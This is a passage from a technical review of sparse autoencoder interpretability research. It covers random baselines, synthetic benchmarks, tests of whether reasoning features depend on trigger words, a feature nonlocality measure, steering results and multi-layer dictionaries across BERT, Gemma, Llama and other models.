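| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The accuracy test measures how well one feature can pick out texts that have a given concept, such as a profession or positive sentiment. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. In the editing test, researchers swap feature values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris.

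Interpretation scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with a nearly random decoder. Some features in the partly random SAEs had labels that sound abstract, such as words expressing kindness and positive traits. The language model itself was trained, so its activations for kind words may well resemble each other, and an SAE may not need a carefully learned direction to detect them. An abstract label is therefore poor evidence that the SAE has isolated an abstract concept, though this result isn't evidence that the model lacks such concepts.

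Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, because no single baseline does so on every measure. The best one for accuracy has a poor editing score, and the best one for editing is weaker on accuracy. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for accuracy and 20 of 30 for editing.

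The baselines are also only partly random. Interpretation scores depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and two of the three baselines have a fully trained encoder. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. A direction can also meet the cosine similarity limit of 0.8 and still have a learned component 0.6 times its length. But when Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter limit of 0.95, accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

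They argue that SAEs may train "lazily", with directions that barely change from their initial values. In one SAE, most directions were still close to those values after 5% of training, when reconstruction had nearly levelled off. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly reports that in SAEs trained with limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the directions from separate runs were hardly more alike than those of random dictionaries.

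In Gemma, fully trained SAEs beat the best baseline on single-feature accuracy by more at layer 19 than at layer 12. The lead grew from 4% to 6% for the BatchTopK SAE and from 0.2% to 9.5% for JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each feature. Deeper layers may contain more that a random dictionary misses, but two layers and three training runs are too few to establish that.

### Tests with known features, and the case for SAEs

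No one has a list of the true features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, a BatchTopK SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 297 features (9%), nearly all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, it recovered only three features. Ordinary TopK did much better on the artificial data, but partly random versions of TopK remained competitive on Gemma.

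If real SAEs behave this way, a dictionary will mostly contain features that occur often at its layer, which would be consistent with the London boroughs missing from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. However, the test has unusually many features active at once, one for every five dimensions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use a roomier setting with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at once. Some features form hierarchies, as "golden retriever" falls under "dog". No SAE recovered the features perfectly, even in this setting. On a scale where 1 means that features fire exactly when they should, the best type of SAE reached about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with the right answers averaged 0.97. Because the data is built from directions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the errors to the SAEs' design and training, not to the theory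 that concepts are directions. Their argument supports the SAE project more than current SAEs, and they conclude that researchers should build better ones.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their SAEs on the same benchmark. With 20 features active, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK. They too say their work criticizes how researchers evaluate SAEs and is "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

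The tests may also be too imprecise to show what training adds. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the standard tests on one unchanged SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found that the scores varied from run to run. For single-feature accuracy, two individual scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the fully trained SAE and the best baseline was 0.03, and Korznikov and colleagues did not find it significant over three runs either. A gap that small doesn't settle whether training helps. Chanin found that scores varied much less on a newer version of the test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, so a difference of 0.004 is enough to be reliable.

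## Whether features respond to meaning or to trigger words

Token entropy, which Heap and colleagues used, measures how many different tokens a feature fires on, but not why. A feature that is active during careful reasoning might respond to the reasoning, or just to words such as "therefore" and "wait" that often come with it. Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing the words while keeping the meaning, or the reverse. They have run these tests most thoroughly on supposed "reasoning features", which have mostly failed them.

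### Picking features by contrast

A common way to look for a high-level feature is to run a model on text with some quality and on text without it, then keep the features whose activity differs most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this for reasoning. They took reasoning text from s1K, a set of 1,000 hard maths problems with detailed solutions, and General Inquiry, a set of 6,000 questions on many subjects with the reasoning behind each answer written out. They compared it with text from the Pile, a large general collection. They sampled 1,000 passages of 64 tokens from each source and recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage.

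They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

For example, if a feature averages 6 on reasoning passages and 4 on ordinary ones, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in both groups, d is 0.8. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Ma and colleagues kept the top 100 features for each model, layer and collection. In their main experiments, the average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04, so the features distinguish the two kinds of text.

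But the texts differ in much more than reasoning. Written-out solutions often use the first person and words like "let" and "but". When Ma and colleagues compared the top 100 features from s1K with the top 100 from General Inquiry, at the same layer of the same Gemma 3 model, only 11 to 32 features were on both lists. A general reasoning feature should appear on both, so many of the listed features probably reflect the subject or style of one collection.

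Comparing good reasoning with bad can also pick out features that track surface differences. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on reasoning attempts that had earned either high or low rewards. Some of its features separated the two groups neatly. However, when a simple classifier that used only words and short phrases was given one good and one bad attempt it hadn't seen before, it ranked them correctly about 75% of the time. One reason is that 99% of the good attempts put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones. The features may therefore have tracked whether the answer was finished. The study was small and used single training runs.

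### Inserting trigger words into unrelated text

To test whether trigger words alone can activate a feature, Ma and colleagues ranked the tokens in the reasoning text, and sequences of two and three tokens, by the feature's average activation on them. They then inserted a few of the top-ranked ones into ordinary passages, using eight methods. The simplest put three tokens at the start of a 64-token passage. Others scattered the tokens through the passage, replaced random words with them, or inserted them along with the words that usually come before them.

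For each feature, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's d. They then classified the feature by the most effective of the eight methods.

| Class | Rise in activation after inserting tokens |
|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of 0.8 or more |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or not statistically significant |

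A reasoning feature should depend on context, because adding three stray words to a news report doesn't make it an argument. Most of the candidate features did not depend on context. In the table below, "any effect" covers the three token-driven classes, and "large effect" covers only features with a d of 0.8 or more. The DeepSeek model is a version of Llama trained to write out its reasoning.

| Model | Layer | s1K: any effect | s1K: large effect | General Inquiry: any effect | General Inquiry: large effect |
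|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 79% | 54% | 83% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 45% | 23% | 56% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 | 75% | 38% | 64% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 90% | 58% | 79% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 | 90% | 63% | 78% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27 | 89% | 66% | 72% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 77% | 46% | 59% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 83% | 37% | 67% | 26% |
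| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 46% | 8% | 43% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 56% | 2% | 43% | 1% |

Ma and colleagues emphasise that 45% to 90% of features were token-driven to some degree, which is the range for the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models. That range includes small effects, and using the best of eight methods makes it easier for a feature to count as token-driven. Large effects are much less common, and they are rare in the Gemma 2 models. The strength of the dependence on trigger words therefore varies a lot between models.

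Sensitivity to inserted words shows no steady trend with depth either. In Gemma 3 12B, the features at layer 22 were less sensitive than those at layers 17 and 27. In Gemma 3 4B, sensitivity barely changed with depth on s1K and fell slightly on General Inquiry. The test covered only middle and later layers, so it can't show whether features in early layers are more sensitive.

They also measured how much of each feature's activation fell on the 30 tokens that activated it most. Those tokens accounted for more than half of the activation in 30% to 52% of the top features on s1K and 63% to 78% on General Inquiry, depending on the model and layer.

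This measure and the insertion test can give different results. At layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, only 32% of the s1K features were concentrated on a few tokens, yet 90% responded to inserted tokens. A feature can evidently respond to a wide range of tokens and still fire when only a few of them are present, so it would have high token entropy without depending much on meaning.

Ma and colleagues measured concentration at every layer of Gemma 3 4B, using s1K, and found that it was lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. This is some of the better evidence that features become less tied to particular words and then more tied to them again near the output, although it comes from mathematical text.

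### Rewording the reasoning

Features that ignored the inserted tokens could still depend on longer phrases or on a style of writing. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these features for each model, layer and collection and used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to look for counterexamples. Gemini proposed what pattern each feature detected, based on the feature's top tokens and the passages that activated it most strongly. It then wrote new text that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the original reasoning.

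A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning text. A paraphrase counted if it activated the feature at less than a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini wrote five of each per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop once three of each had succeeded. In the main experiments, it examined 248 features and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Most searches took one or two rounds.

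One feature in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B had fired on a passage about multiplying 63 by 400 in two steps. It also fired on instructions for packing china, in which someone wraps the plates "separately" and the cups "individually". It did not fire on a paraphrase about how patterns such as powers of ten simplify large multiplications. Gemini labeled the feature as a detector of words for handling things one at a time. Another feature fired on advice to hikers about what they "first need to" do to cross a mountain pass.

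These are good examples of features that aren't specific to reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that the features aren't abstract. Packing china and multiplying in steps both divide a task into parts. A feature for dividing up tasks would be fairly abstract even though it isn't about reasoning. The failed paraphrases count against that interpretation, but some of them change more than the wording. In one original passage, the writer plans an answer and says "I first needed to consider the current state of AI research". The paraphrase gives only the conclusion, that generative AI is advancing quickly. Because it leaves out the planning, even a perfect planning feature should stay off.

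The search also looks for failures and stops after finding a few, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary paraphrase would switch a feature off. Ma and colleagues don't report trying it on a feature already known to be robust, which would have shown that a feature can pass.

A later experiment with fixed test passages avoids some of these problems. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (giving up on one approach and trying another). For each kind, they used 400 passages to find the best feature in a dictionary and set a threshold that at most 5% of unrelated texts exceeded. They then had a model rewrite 100 other passages in two ways, once keeping the reasoning but removing the usual cue words, and once keeping cue words but removing the reasoning.

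In layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, the backtracking feature of an ordinary SAE detected fewer than 5% of the passages without cue words, which is no better than its permitted rate of false alarms on unrelated text. A temporal SAE, which is trained so that neighbouring tokens tend to share features, also stayed below 5%. But an SAE trained on the average vector of a whole passage had a feature that detected 66%, so layer 21 does contain the information needed to detect backtracking without cue words.

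The comparison was deliberately hard on the ordinary SAE, because the rewriting removed the words its features had fired on. The score was the average of how often the SAE detected reasoning without cue words and how often it stayed off when the cue words appeared without reasoning. Across all five kinds of reasoning, the ordinary SAE scored 46.6%, below the 50% that a feature that never fired would score.

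Wang and colleagues also estimated how common high-level features are. They sampled 1,000 features at random from the ordinary dictionary and had a language model read ten strongly activating passages for each. A feature passed if at least six passages shared a meaning or function and no simple rule about wording or punctuation could explain them. Only 17.2% passed. Random sampling avoids the bias of hand-picked examples, but the estimate covers one layer and leaves out weak activations.

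### Why an SAE might keep the cue and lose the meaning

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect these failures. They model a vector from a reasoning passage as the sum of two parts:

h = a·v + b·g

Here v is the fixed direction of a cue such as "wait". The vector g represents what varies between different ways of expressing the reasoning, and it is spread at random over many other directions. Suppose the dictionary has one feature for each of these directions, all at right angles to one another. With the usual sparsity penalty λ, the best activation for each feature is the size of the input's component along that feature's direction minus λ/2, or zero if the component is smaller than λ/2.

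For example, suppose a and b both equal 1, λ is 0.2, and g is spread over 1,000 directions. The cue's activation falls only from 1 to 0.9. The other features typically have a size of about 0.03, well below the cut-off of 0.1, so nearly all of them become zero. The cue keeps 81% of its squared length, while the varying part keeps less than 0.2% on average. A TopK SAE has a similar bias, because it keeps only the few largest activations. The cue's is almost certain to be among them, and most of the other thousand become zero.

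This argument's weakness is that it assumes the cue is the only thing reasoning passages have in common. If a model had a single direction for "this approach has failed" that was active regardless of wording, an SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". The mathematics shows how an SAE could lose meaning that a model spreads over many directions, but not whether real models spread it that way. Ma and colleagues present the mathematics as motivation for their tests and accept that reasoning might be distributed over many features.

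Work on emotion gives some reason to think that a model can represent more than its individual features reveal. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched and a small urn nearby. Keeman then used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's whole activation vector. In six Llama and Gemma models, the probes separated these scenes from neutral ones perfectly, and did so from early layers. When identifying which of eight emotions a text conveyed, they scored 1% to 7% lower on these scenes than on text with emotion words.

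A probe can combine every dimension of the vector, so it can find information that no single feature isolates. But a scene without emotion words can still contain verbal clues, such as "urn". *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examined a similar claim about stories whose writer was not allowed to name the emotion. Averages of fixed word vectors, which don't reflect word order or context, reproduced much of the evidence for that claim. Paraphrase tests have a similar weakness, because a paraphrase usually keeps some of the original words or uses closely related ones.

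### How to calculate feature nonlocality

The insertion and paraphrase tests depend on which texts the researchers choose, and the paraphrase test also needs a language model to write new ones. Feature nonlocality, Lin and colleagues' measure of context width, needs neither contrasting texts nor a language model as a judge.

The calculation starts from the 32 places where the feature is most active in a collection of text. At each place, take the 128 tokens that end with the activating token. For each position t, calculate the gradient of the feature's activation z with respect to the input vector x at that position. The gradient tells us how much z would change if x changed slightly. Its squared length is the position's influence:

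J(t) = ‖∂z/∂x(t)‖²

Then, as with token entropy, divide each influence by the total and take the entropy of the resulting shares:

p(t) = J(t) / ΣJ

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The feature's nonlocality is the average of H over the 32 places. This table shows what different patterns of influence would give.

| Where the influence falls | Calculation | Nonlocality |
|---|---|---|
| All on one position | 1 × 0 | 0 bits |
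| Half on one position, half spread evenly over 32 others | ½ × 1 + 32 × 1/64 × 6 | 3.5 bits |
| Evenly on 32 positions | 32 × 1/32 × 5 | 5 bits |

The formula does not account for distance. A feature that depended entirely on one word 100 tokens earlier would score 0 bits, the same as one that depended only on the current word. Squaring the gradient lengths also gives more weight to the strongest influences, since a position with a gradient three times as long as another's gets nine times the share.

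### Nonlocality across layers and within one layer

Average nonlocality rises up to the middle layers and then plateaus, and this pattern hardly depends on the type of text. Lin and colleagues found almost the same profile on Wikipedia articles, school maths problems and Python code in each of the three largest models they tested.

They also applied the formula to the residual stream vector without an SAE, and its nonlocality followed broadly the same curve. Much of the trend may therefore come from attention, which mixes more of the text into every vector in later layers. More of the text would then tend to influence a feature in a later layer, whether or not the feature represented anything more abstract.

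Nonlocality stays high near the output, while in Gemma 3 4B concentration on particular tokens increases again there. Both can be true: for example, a late feature that helps predict the next word might use a lot of context and still fire on only a few tokens.

Features within a single layer also differ greatly in nonlocality. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a feature for people named Robert has a nonlocality of about 1 bit, and nearly all of the influence comes from the name itself. A feature for relative clauses has about 3.2 bits, and one for expressions of uncertainty has about 5 bits, the value it would have if 32 positions had equal influence.

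### Agreement with the insertion and paraphrase tests

Lin and colleagues reran the insertion test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and obtained nearly the same classes as Ma and colleagues. They compared the results with nonlocality at four layers. Features with higher nonlocality responded less to inserted tokens, with rank correlations from −0.39 to −0.46. A randomly chosen context-dependent feature had higher nonlocality than a randomly chosen token-driven one 73% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

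The agreement is useful but moderate, and it leaves out the features between those two classes. The averages are also close. Even at layer 12, where the separation was best, token-driven features averaged 4.19 bits and context-dependent ones 4.71 bits.

For paraphrases, they adapted the method of Ma and colleagues. Their version compares a feature's activation on a paraphrase with its activation on the same passage with the tokens shuffled, which keeps the words but destroys the meaning. For each version, they calculated how much of the original activation remained:

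retention = (activation on new version − activation on unrelated text) / (activation on original − activation on unrelated text)

A feature's score is its median retention on paraphrases minus its median retention on shuffled text. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 on the original, 7 on the paraphrase, 4 on the shuffled version and 1 on unrelated text. Measured above the unrelated-text baseline, it retains 6/9 of its activation under paraphrase and 3/9 under shuffling, which gives a score of 0.33. A negative score means that the feature retains more activation when the words are kept than when the meaning is kept. This is a fairer test than a search for failures because it uses each feature's typical result.

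Over 96 features, this score had a rank correlation of 0.27 with nonlocality. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011), but it is weak, so many features with high nonlocality must have done poorly on paraphrases.

Nonlocality also gives different results from methods that select reasoning features by their trigger words. Lin and colleagues compared it with ReasonScore, which ranks features by their activity on a list of words associated with reasoning, and found a slightly negative correlation of −0.21. Features selected by contrast, which fired at least 100 times as often on reasoning text as on ordinary chat, averaged 5.56 bits, slightly above the 5.05 bits for the whole dictionary. Selection by contrast therefore does seem to pick features that use more context, even though many of those it picks fail the insertion test.

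### Limits of nonlocality

Rankings by nonlocality depend on the text more in some models than in others. Lin and colleagues ranked 2,000 features per layer separately on Wikipedia, maths problems and code, and averaged the rank correlations between the three. They also estimated how much of the disagreement came from noise by comparing two halves of the same collection.

| Model | Correlation between texts, at three depths | After correcting for noise |
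|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88, 0.80, 0.72 | 0.89, 0.84, 0.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77, 0.71, 0.67 | 0.80, 0.78, 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61, 0.40, 0.44 | 0.67, 0.53, 0.56 |

In Llama 3 8B, a feature that uses a lot of context in an encyclopedia article may use much less in a computer program. In all three models, the rankings are most stable at the earliest of the three depths, so the measure is less reliable in the layers where researchers expect to find abstract features.

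A feature's label also isn't enough to tell whether the feature is nonlocal. These three features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B have nearly interchangeable labels.

| Label | Nonlocality |
|---|---|
| Conditional language and uncertainty expressions | 5.1 bits |
| Conditional statements and expressions of uncertainty | 3.2 bits |
| Conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes | 1.4 bits |

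The last feature may respond mainly to individual words such as "might", while the one at the top uses much more of the passage. Lin and colleagues describe two features for "beauty", one that fires on the word and one that fires on the description of a beautiful scene. Their decoder directions would be a better clue to this difference than their labels, because features with similar directions tend to have similar nonlocality, even when their subjects are unrelated. For example, the closest neighbours of the "Robert" feature include one for the word "once" and one for terms about smoking, both with low nonlocality.

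The measure can reveal features that are simpler than they sound. Lin and colleagues checked the features that another team had chosen for a safety defence and found that most responded to position in the text rather than to its content.

High nonlocality is much harder to interpret. A feature that tracked the number of commas in a passage would depend on many positions without representing any theme or relation. A few inserted words were enough to strongly activate the token-driven features in the DeepSeek model, yet even these features averaged more than 4 bits, far above the "Robert" feature.

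### Amplifying the features

If these features took part in reasoning, amplifying them might improve a model's answers. Ma and colleagues amplified each of the top three features from layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B. On competition maths problems, accuracy stayed at 26.7% with one feature and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% with the other two. On hard science questions, it fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They note that this is weak evidence of what the features represent, because steering can change a model's style without changing its reasoning.

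Lin and colleagues amplified the 20% of features in the dictionary with the highest nonlocality, all at once. For comparison, they did the same with the 20% with the lowest nonlocality and with random sets of the same size. They tested the DeepSeek model on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and several models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a standard multiple-choice exam. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

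| Model and test | Unsteered | High nonlocality | Low nonlocality | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19, MATH-500 | 86.5 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19, MMLU-Pro | 53.3 | 56.7 | 52.5 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20, MMLU-Pro | 44.0 | 42.4 | 38.8 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18, MMLU-Pro | 75.2 | 74.7 | 75.2 | 75.5 |

On MATH-500, amplifying high-nonlocality features raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but amplifying random features raised it by 3.6, and the one-point difference is barely distinguishable from zero. In the MMLU-Pro results in the table, random features did better than high-nonlocality ones, though the DeepSeek comparison used only 120 questions. At some other layers of Gemma and Qwen3, high-nonlocality features beat random ones by up to 1.6 points, but they never raised accuracy more than 0.1 points above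 the unsteered model. Lin and colleagues point out that the unsteered DeepSeek model, unlike the other two, sometimes breaks down while generating text. Amplifying almost any large set of features may reduce those breakdowns, which would explain why even random features helped.

The clearest difference was in how much the features reduced accuracy. When the researchers amplified a smaller set of features in Gemma 2 9B much more strongly, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 8.3% with low-nonlocality features, 40.7% with high-nonlocality features, and 41.5% with random ones. In this model, low nonlocality identified features that were harmful to amplify, but neither group improved accuracy.

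## One dictionary trained on all layers

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, which makes it hard to follow a concept through a model. Feature 30 in a layer-4 dictionary has no connection with feature 30 in a layer-8 dictionary, and the two dictionaries may differ for reasons other than depth. The simplest solution is to train one dictionary on vectors pooled from every layer. Each feature then has the same direction at every layer, and researchers can record where it is active.

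### Sparse coding on BERT

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained one dictionary on vectors from all layers of BERT, a 12-layer Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. They reasoned that each layer adds to the vector it receives, so a vector at any depth should combine features from all the layers before it, and one dictionary could describe the vectors at every layer.

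They used non-negative sparse coding, an older method that has a dictionary but no encoder. For each vector x, it searches for the list of feature activations α that makes this sum smallest, with no activation below zero:

½‖x − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

Φ holds the feature directions, like the decoder matrix of an SAE, and the sum has the same two parts as the standard SAE loss. Training alternates between finding the activations and adjusting Φ.

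To see where in the model each feature matters most, Yun and colleagues averaged its 1,000 largest activations at each layer to get an importance score. Each feature's scores form a smooth curve across the layers. Features whose scores peaked early usually corresponded to one sense of a word, and the paper calls these low-level. Those that peaked after layer 6 corresponded to patterns within a sentence (mid-level) or to dependencies across a longer passage (high-level).

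### Following "left" through the layers

One low-level feature responds to the word "left". At layer 0, its strongest examples mix several uses, including a left hand, the left wing of a party and banks that were "left broke". At layer 2, most of the examples are about leaving, and Yun and colleagues report that at layer 4 all of them are.

They checked this on the Brown corpus, English texts in which people have marked each word's part of speech. At layer 0, the feature was about equally active on "left" as a verb and on its other uses. At layer 2 it was more active on the verb, and by layer 4 its activation separated the two almost completely. Using only this activation, a simple classifier identified whether "left" was a verb with an F1 score of 96.5. (F1 combines the share of "verb" answers that are right with the share of verbs found, and 100 is perfect.) A version of BERT fine-tuned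 to tag parts of speech scored 96.3, and an older tagger scored 94.1.

So a single feature can carry nearly all the information needed for this distinction. The feature isn't really better than the taggers, because they have to handle every English word, while the classifier only had to learn a cut-off for "left". The test also doesn't measure word sense beyond the part of speech. The paper's longer list of layer-4 examples includes a man who left everything to his son and a government that left thousands unemployed, so the feature seems to detect the verb in general and not just departures.

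Whether this feature becomes more abstract depends on how abstraction is defined. Its activation comes to depend on context, but it still fires on only one word, so its token entropy would stay near zero at every layer.

### Adjectives, unit conversions and biographies

For ten mid-level features, Yun and colleagues took the 200 words that activated each feature most strongly at a given layer and counted how many fitted the pattern they had identified for that feature. The patterns emerge at different layers for different features, as six of the ten illustrate.

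| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion, such as inches followed by centimetres in brackets | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| An institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| A list of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Doing something again or renewing it | 74.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Something unfortunate happening | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
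| African names | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At layers 4 and 6, the unit-conversion feature also fires on other text with brackets and numbers, such as football scores and actors' names in brackets after their characters' names. It seems to respond to parts of the pattern at these layers and to the whole pattern only at later ones.

But the features don't appear in order of abstractness, so the layer where a feature peaks doesn't reliably show how abstract it is. The feature for misfortune, which covers frostbite, fires and deaths, is almost fully formed at layer 4, while the one for unit conversion, which is largely a matter of brackets and numbers, takes until layer 10. The mid-level group also includes a feature for the possessive "'s", and the low-level group has one for vegetation that responds to trees as well as plants.

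Another mid-level feature responds to runs of adjectives. This response begins at layer 4 and is reliable by layer 8. The researchers tested it by altering a sentence from an album review and measuring the feature's activation at layer 8.

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Original, with "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun" | 9.5 |
| Different positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
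| New sentence praising a book with three adjectives | 7.9 |
| Three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives, such as "smooth" and "electronic" | 6.2 |
| Three adjectives replaced with a marker for an unknown word | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence about a game | 0.0 |

The feature doesn't depend on particular words, but "runs of adjectives" may not be the right description. Replacing the adjectives with neutral ones lowers the activation more than removing three of them, and the examples in the paper come mostly from reviews, so the feature may respond partly to critics' opinions. A list of adjectives describing a rock sample, for example, would help to separate the two explanations, but every list in the test describes an album or a book.

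The importance score can't separate mid-level features from high-level ones because their curves look alike. Yun and colleagues separated them by hand, reading each feature's strongest examples with help from LIME, which estimates how much each word contributes to the feature's activation. LIME hides random words in a passage, records how the activation changes, and fits a linear model that gives each word a weight. If the important words are spread over a long stretch of text, the feature counts as high-level.

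One high-level feature fires on the openings of biographies, where the birth date, names, family relations and career all have large weights. Another fires when a passage repeats itself, whether the repeated words are a line from a song or an entry in a list of airline passengers. This feature is abstract in the sense that it represents a relation, the match between two stretches of text. The study offers good examples of abstract features in later layers, but depth alone sorts the features into only two groups, and the third comes from the researchers' interpretation.

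### Multi-layer SAEs

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They treated the vector at each layer as a separate training example, so a passage of 100 tokens in a 12-layer model gives 1,200 examples. They trained TopK SAEs on a billion tokens, usually with 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions and 32 features active per vector. Most of the language models were from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

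Because vectors get longer in later layers, minimising squared error would have made the SAE concentrate on those layers. Lawson and colleagues instead minimised the share of variance that the reconstruction left unexplained. This share was 8% to 11% for the Pythia models and GPT-2 Small, and the multi-layer SAEs did about as well as single-layer ones. It was much higher for Gemma 2 2B (21%) and Llama 3.2 3B (30%), so the results for those models are less reliable.

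They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream keeps what earlier layers have written. Across 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers. But in a single prompt, most of the active features were active at only one layer. A feature might fire only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another.

### Measuring the spread over layers

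To measure this, Lawson and colleagues turned each feature's activations on a token into shares:

p(ℓ) = activation at layer ℓ / total activation at all layers

The variance of the layer number under these shares is zero if the feature is active at only one layer, and grows as the activity spreads out. Suppose a feature in a 12-layer model fires on four tokens:

| Token | Where the feature is active | Mean layer | Variance |
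|---|---|---|---|
| First | All at layer 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | All at layer 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Third | All at layer 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Fourth | Half at layer 9, half at layer 11 | 10 | 1 |

The average variance for a single token is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.25. The mean layers 2, 4, 8 and 10 have a variance of 10, so the variance for all four tokens together is 10 + 0.25 = 10.25. The single-token average is about 2.4% of that. If the feature had been equally active from layer 4 through layer 12 on every token, both variances would be 6.67 and the ratio would be 100%.

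In the trained SAEs, the ratio was roughly 1% to 10%. The paper's summary describes the difference as about two orders of magnitude, which matches 1% but not 10%. Either way, most of a feature's spread over layers comes from differences between tokens.

A separate ratio divides the variance across layers of a typical feature's activity, over all its tokens, by the variance of all features' activity together. It was between 54% and 88%, and generally higher in larger models, where the vectors at neighbouring layers are also more alike. In the example, the feature's variance is 10.25. If all features' activity together were spread evenly over the 12 layers, its variance would be 11.9 and the ratio would be 86%.

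In larger dictionaries, this variance ratio was higher, but features were active at fewer layers on average. This is possible because variance depends on how far apart the layers are, so a feature active only at layers 1 and 12 has a higher variance than one active at layers 5, 6 and 7.

These results also raise another possible explanation for the smooth importance curves in the BERT study. Yun and colleagues concluded from the curves that a feature learned early is carried through to the end with gradually decreasing weight. But the score at each layer averages that layer's own 1,000 strongest examples, which can be different words in different texts, so the curve could be smooth even if the feature never stayed on from one layer to the next for any single word. The models and methods differ, so Lawson and colleagues' result doesn't prove that this happened in BERT, but the curves can't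 rule it out.

Lawson and colleagues didn't label features or test what they mean, so their work doesn't show whether deeper features are more abstract. It does complicate the question, because a feature that is active at layer 3 for one token and layer 9 for another has no single depth to compare with its abstractness. Its average layer could be 6 even if it were never active at layer 6.

### Why a feature might switch off

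A feature can stop activating even though the model still represents the information, possibly because the model represents the same concept in a different direction at another layer. Researchers call this feature drift. A dictionary with fixed directions would then need another feature for the concept, or would miss it.

Lawson and colleagues tested whether changes of direction were the main problem by using the tuned lens, an existing tool that learns a linear map from each layer's vectors to those of the final layer. They applied the map before the encoder and reversed it after the decoder. If changes of direction were the main problem, features should then have stayed on across many more layers. The single-token ratio rose only modestly, and part of that rise may have come from a decrease in its denominator, the spread over all tokens. The other ratio fell to between 37% and 41%.

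This is some evidence that drift is not the whole explanation, but the tuned lens is an imperfect test. Its maps are trained to reproduce the model's final predictions, so they may not align features that have little effect on the next word. *SharedSAE* (2026), a method for image generators, instead learns the alignment and the dictionary together, using a small adapter for each of four blocks of the network. A similar design for language models might test the drift explanation more directly.

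Lawson and colleagues also looked for duplicates, meaning features that represent the same thing at different layers. Many duplicates should produce many pairs of similar decoder directions. They compared the real dictionaries with an artificial one made of noisy copies, where the similarities had a clear second peak around 0.5. The real dictionaries had few such pairs. However, this check finds only duplicates that point in similar directions. If the "Robert" directions at layers 2 and 9 were nearly perpendicular, the check would miss them.

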